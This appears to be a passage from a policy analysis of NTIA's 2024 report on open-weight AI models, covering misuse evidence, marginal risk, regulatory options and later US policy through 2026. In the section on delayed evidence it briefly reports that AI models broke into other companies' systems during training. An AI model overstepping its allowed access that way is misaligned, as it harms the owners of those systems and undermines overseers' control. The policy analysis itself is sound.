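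### How strong was the evidence of harm?

Opponents of restrictions said the safety groups had not shown much actual danger. In Stanford HAI's comment (2024), researchers at Stanford and Princeton asked NTIA to judge open models by their marginal risk. The International Center for Law & Economics wanted solid evidence before the government intervened at all.

The evidence on biological weapons was weak in 2024. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security acknowledged that in several small studies, people with access to leading language models did not plan attacks significantly better than people who had only a search engine. Even with a plan, an attacker would still need materials and laboratory skill to make a weapon.

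The center had several replies. In OpenAI's study, experts who used GPT-4 scored higher on all five measures of accuracy, although no difference was statistically significant. If the measures were independent and GPT-4 made no difference, all five would favour GPT-4 by luck only about once in 32 tries. But the same people produced all five scores, so the measures were not independent and the result is weaker evidence than that figure implies. The studies are best read as too small to rule out a modest effect.

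The center also noted that nobody had tested models trained specifically on relevant scientific literature, or language models working together with biological design tools, and that automation was reducing the hands-on skill needed for laboratory work. It rightly used these points to argue for more research and preparation, but they would not have justified a ban on Llama 2.

There was more evidence of misuse in cybercrime, though not of great harm. NTIA cited a report from the security company CrowdStrike that criminals had used Llama 2 in designing a tool to steal employees' login details. It also cited the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, which expected that in the near term mainly attackers who were already capable would benefit from using AI to find and exploit software flaws. The centre thought this might change as better models spread.

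The clearest harm came from smaller models. Thorn, a group that protects children from sexual abuse, told NTIA that people were already using open models to create abusive images of children. The Future Society pointed to fake pornography of real people made with versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The largest version of Stable Diffusion then available had about 3 billion parameters. A rule aimed only at large models and weapons would not have covered either problem.

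The 2024 studies provide little evidence about the much stronger models that developers publish now. Zuckerberg's point that biological and chemical attacks have been rare is weak evidence about how much a model helps, because few people want to carry out such an attack and fewer have the means. A better test would remove a current open-weight model's safeguards, train it further on the subject, give it to volunteers, and compare their plans with those of people using a closed model or a search engine.

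### Safety research and foreign models

Restrictions could also make AI less safe by shutting out the people who study it. MLCommons, an industry group that develops standard tests for AI, told NTIA that open-weight models are important for building safety benchmarks. MIRI agreed that limiting access has risks, because far more outside researchers can examine an open model. It proposed that the government support ways to give researchers limited access to a model's internals without publishing the weights.

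That would preserve much of the research if access were broad and the developer could not refuse its critics. A scheme run by the developer alone might favour well-known universities and friendly researchers. Many biological design tools come from academic laboratories, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology pointed out that these laboratories often lack the money and staff to run a controlled service, so a rule against publishing weights could mean that nobody outside the laboratory uses the model.

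The other objection was that American rules do not bind foreign developers. The Center for Data Innovation (2024) compared restrictions on open models with past attempts to control encryption, and predicted that the restrictions would make the US less competitive without reducing the risk. RAND and Johns Hopkins had partly anticipated this objection. RAND advised the government to consider which foreign developers could build an equally capable model before trying to control one, and to coordinate with other countries. Johns Hopkins wanted NTIA to ask whether an equally risky alternative would be available from abroad before recommending export controls.

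The Chinese lead in open-weight models has made this objection much stronger than it was in 2024. Withers's suggestion addresses it better than a fixed limit would, because the level at which release becomes a concern rises with the best Chinese model. The US would have little reason to block a model like Muse Spark Open if a Chinese company had already published its equal, but it could still hold back the few American models that are clearly ahead. The suggestion would not help with a dangerous model that a Chinese company published first. For that, the US would need an agreement with China or better defences against the attacks themselves.

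## How did NTIA weigh the two sides, and what became of its advice?

NTIA reported on 30 July 2024 that the evidence justified neither restricting open-weight models at that time nor ruling out restrictions in the future. It advised the government to watch for specific dangers and prepare to act on them, but admitted that the government could not yet do this for many of the risks.

The press release sounded more favorable to Meta than the report was. In it, NTIA (2024) announced its support for open models, and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo spoke of "embracing openness". But in a fact sheet issued the same day, NTIA (2024) limited its advice against restrictions to "currently available systems". In the report itself, NTIA said that models were changing too fast for anyone to conclude whether open weights added more risk than benefit.

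### The three options

NTIA considered restricting open weights, monitoring them while preparing to act, and accepting or promoting openness.

Restriction could mean a ban on publishing certain weights, export controls, a licence requirement before release, or a staged release in which access widens as the developer learns about the risks. NTIA thought restricting weights might make it harder to design biological weapons and might slow rival states. It had little evidence for the effect on weapons design, and in an endnote it quoted the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security on the gaps in the research.

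The drawbacks of restriction were clearer. Outsiders would find it harder to examine models and do safety research, and investment might move abroad, where developers could still publish weights. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, because some courts have treated code as speech. NTIA noted that at least one legal writer disagreed. It thought a limit based on what a model can do, such as evade human control, would face fewer legal challenges than one based on what the model expresses.

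Accepting openness would burden developers least, and the government could also promote it through subsidies or its own purchasing. NTIA rejected this as the main policy because the government would learn less about the risks and have fewer ways to respond, though NTIA kept the idea of subsidies.

That left monitoring, which would give the government time to hire experts and allow narrower rules later. NTIA acknowledged that monitoring would cost public money, burden small companies and possibly expose trade secrets. If done badly, it could use up the money without improving safety much.

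NTIA's main reason for waiting was that a ban would cut off the evidence needed to decide whether one was justified. Like Barrett's trial period, waiting for evidence works better for common misuse such as fraud than for a rare catastrophe, where the first clear evidence might be the catastrophe itself.

### A third condition for marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues had compared open-weight models with closed models and existing technology. NTIA adopted both comparisons and made the second stricter by expanding "existing technology" to include AI models too small to meet the executive order's definition. It also added a condition that, before restricting a future model's weights, the government should ask whether the model would add substantially to the risk from weights already public.

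The reasoning is sound, since nobody can withdraw weights that are already in circulation. But the condition can let risk build up in small steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the government would restrict any model that enabled 50 extra scams a month. Five developers then publish models one after another, and each model adds 40. None reaches the limit, but together they add 200 scams a month.

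NTIA recognized part of this problem. It warned that the existence of equally unsafe models does not make it wise to publish another. It also recommended setting thresholds for each risk. These would catch the build-up of harm if officials measured the total and not only what the latest model adds.

Commenters had reported abusive sexual images made with models of fewer than 10 billion parameters. NTIA discussed these images, though it had to assess larger models. Under the stricter comparison with small models, this harm, the clearest from open weights, does not count as a marginal risk of the larger models if they are no worse in this respect.

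### Evidence that may come too late

NTIA wrote that, for weapons, "no current models, proprietary or widely available, offer uplift" over information on the internet. This claim was firmer than its evidence, because NTIA also wrote in the same chapter that the comparison between open models, closed models and search engines "remains unclear". In an endnote, it named a possible exception, Google's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. NTIA expected more danger from future models that reason better over many steps, or that developers train on confidential or carefully selected weapons-related data.

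NTIA said much less about AI systems escaping human control, which was MIRI's central worry. In an endnote, it called this risk speculative and explained that AI agents, systems that take actions by themselves, could not yet carry out complex tasks independently. That was a fair description in 2024 but soon became outdated. By August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both acknowledged that their models had broken into other companies' systems during training, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. NTIA's endnote had already observed that users can give an open-weight model more permissions than its developer intended.

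NTIA acknowledged the main weakness of waiting. Researchers mostly study models already released, so they might find the evidence for a restriction only after the dangerous model was out.

NTIA treated the best closed models as an early warning of what open models might soon be able to do. It called the time open models take to catch up the "policymaking runway" and advised the government to measure it. It also recommended auditing closed models that were ahead of the open ones, with the audits compulsory where the law allowed. Closed developers would therefore face much of the scrutiny, even though the concern was about open weights.

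Open-weight models may catch up with closed ones before a government that starts from nothing can respond. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compares models on an index of hacking ability kept by the research organisation Epoch AI. The top open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Biden's order gave NTIA nine months just to write a report. To act within six months, officials would need to have the rule and the legal power to impose it ready beforehand.

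There may also be no time to prepare if the first model with a dangerous ability is open-weight. This could happen in biology, where most design tools were already open models in 2024.

### How a decision might work

An appendix to the report contains a decision table for one danger, that AI enables more people to make a weapon. NTIA offered the table as an illustration of the process and left the real thresholds to specialists. Officials would ask how much training a person needs to make the weapon with a model's help, and how easily that person can get the materials.

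Suppose testers find that someone with a specialised master's degree could make the weapon with materials from a specialist supplier whose sales no law restricts. In NTIA's example, officials would consider either limiting access to that class of models, including its open weights, or restricting the materials. Here are that case and three others from the sixteen in the table.

| Who could make the weapon with a model's help | Specialist supplier of the materials | What officials would consider |
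|---|---|---|
| Someone with a specialised doctorate | No legal restrictions | Restricting the materials |
| Someone with a specialised master's degree | No legal restrictions | Limiting access to models, or restricting the materials |
| Someone with a specialised master's degree | Heavily regulated | Doing nothing |
| An average adult | Heavily regulated | Limiting access to models |

If the government licenses sellers and buyers of the materials, the case of the person with the master's degree no longer justifies any limit on weights. This supports Zuckerberg's later suggestion to control physical materials, provided that suppliers turn the wrong buyers away. But if an average adult could make the weapon despite strict controls on materials, limiting the models is the only remaining measure in the table.

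The method is useful because it makes officials decide in advance what finding would change their minds, which Meta had not done for its own releases. Its weak point is measurement, because somebody has to estimate what a person with a given education could do with the model's help before the weights are public.

### Whose comments did NTIA cite?

The endnotes show which comments NTIA cited, but they are weak evidence of influence, since officials may have learned from other comments or cited some only to support views they already held. NTIA also held two public events and consulted widely outside the written process.

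One endnote in NTIA's report cites 17 comments in support of marginal risk, including those from Meta, Microsoft, the US Chamber of Commerce, the consumer group Public Knowledge, the Center for Democracy & Technology (a digital-rights group), academic researchers and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Nobody can credit Meta with NTIA's choice of this framework, because support for it was broad and Kapoor and colleagues had proposed it first.

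The only other endnote that cites Meta gives the Center for AI Policy's estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones and notes that Meta disagrees. NTIA partly sided with the Center for AI Policy by advising the government to measure the lag. It cites that group nowhere else and does not cite MIRI at all.

Neither Meta nor the Center for AI Policy appears in the endnotes to the policy chapter, where NTIA compared its three options. NTIA cited RAND on structured access and Anthony Barrett on staged release to describe what restriction might look like. For the drawbacks of restriction, it cited manufacturers, the software company Databricks, the research group EleutherAI, academics and the Center for Democracy & Technology. On how to monitor, it cited Google, IBM and a working group on AI policy.

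NTIA cited some commenters on more than one side. It cited RAND again for saying that published weights can help safety research, and Google for warning that open models may speed up harms such as fake images and disinformation.

The Johns Hopkins comment came closest to NTIA's conclusion of all the comments NTIA quotes. It wanted the government to prepare export controls without imposing them yet, a passage NTIA quotes in an endnote on uncertainty. The similarity doesn't show that the comment influenced NTIA, since preparing and waiting is also a natural compromise for an agency that finds the evidence inconclusive.

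### What each side got

Meta got the result it most wanted, no immediate restriction, but NTIA kept open the possibility of requiring licences before release or completely banning a model's distribution. NTIA also allowed for compulsory audits, although Meta had wanted to put off compulsory tests.

NTIA accepted computing power as a first filter for choosing which models to examine, despite Meta's opposition. But it agreed with Meta that numerical thresholds go out of date, and cited Meta's own models as an example. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, beat the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on several tests, although only the larger model was big enough to meet the executive order's definition. NTIA listed ten factors to consider, including a model's training data, measured abilities and number of users.

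The safety groups got a plan for monitoring and NTIA's acknowledgment that the lag matters. NTIA also advised the government to set criteria for which models should be tested before their weights become widely available, and to publish the test results as far as possible. This was close to what the groups wanted, but it did not require developers to wait for a test before releasing weights, and NTIA set no deadline for the criteria.

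The two sides disagreed about what to do when nobody knows whether a model is dangerous, and on this NTIA was closer to Meta. It would consider intervening once the added risks "substantially outweigh" the added benefits, and it wanted significant evidence before any limit on access. MIRI had wanted the burden of proof to fall on the developer, but NTIA's rule would let developers release a model whose danger had not been established.

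This decision was reasonable for the models of 2024 because the evidence of serious danger was weak. It was sound policy for later models only if the government built the monitoring system. Without that system, NTIA's advice amounted to accepting openness, the option it had rejected.

### What happened to the monitoring system?

Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, less than six months after the report. NTIA had counted on that order for evidence, because it provided for the government to collect developers' test results for certain powerful models. The AI Safety Institute, which NTIA expected to test leading models before and after their release, was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

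The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight models as a way to spread American technology abroad. This was Meta's argument about leadership, and NTIA's third option. The plan also kept part of the second option by assigning CAISI to evaluate advanced models for national security risks.

CAISI has publicly evaluated Chinese models, first DeepSeek's in 2025 and then, with the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, Kimi K3 from Moonshot, which had published the weights of earlier Kimi models. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares K3 with other models on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build a complete working attack from a known software flaw. NTIA wanted the government to use comparisons like this to measure the runway.

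The government has been less willing to test American open-weight models. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that lets the government access certain models during the 30 days before release, Xinhua reported. On 4 August officials explained the resulting framework to leading AI companies. Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (2026) cites two sources for the decision not to test these models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes the exemption more narrowly, as covering open-weight models made by US companies.

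Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the review is voluntary even for closed models. Xinhua, citing American media, said that developers would submit only closed American models with "state-of-the-art" hacking ability on benchmarks. Companies and officials might disagree about which models qualify. This criterion could also miss a model that is unremarkable at hacking but unusually helpful to someone making a biological weapon.

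One could defend the exemption with NTIA's own reasoning. If American open-weight models trail the best closed ones, tests of the closed models give early warning of capabilities that open models may later have. NTIA's third condition also gives little reason to hold back an American model that a Chinese company has already matched.

But NTIA also wanted some models tested before their weights became public, with good reason. A test of a closed model shows that an ability exists, but not whether a particular open-weight model has it yet. The exemption also leaves irreversible releases out of review. According to Xinhua, exempt models might face review later if their abilities increase sharply, but by then their weights might already be public.

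By late 2026 the government had built some of what NTIA recommended: a technical institute that tests models, some published comparisons with Chinese models, and a voluntary process for examining the strongest closed American models before release. It had not adopted NTIA's proposal for testing models before their weights become public, at least for American developers. Its nearest equivalent to a risk threshold was the phrase "state-of-the-art". Outsiders could not check how officials applied it because the White House had not released the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.
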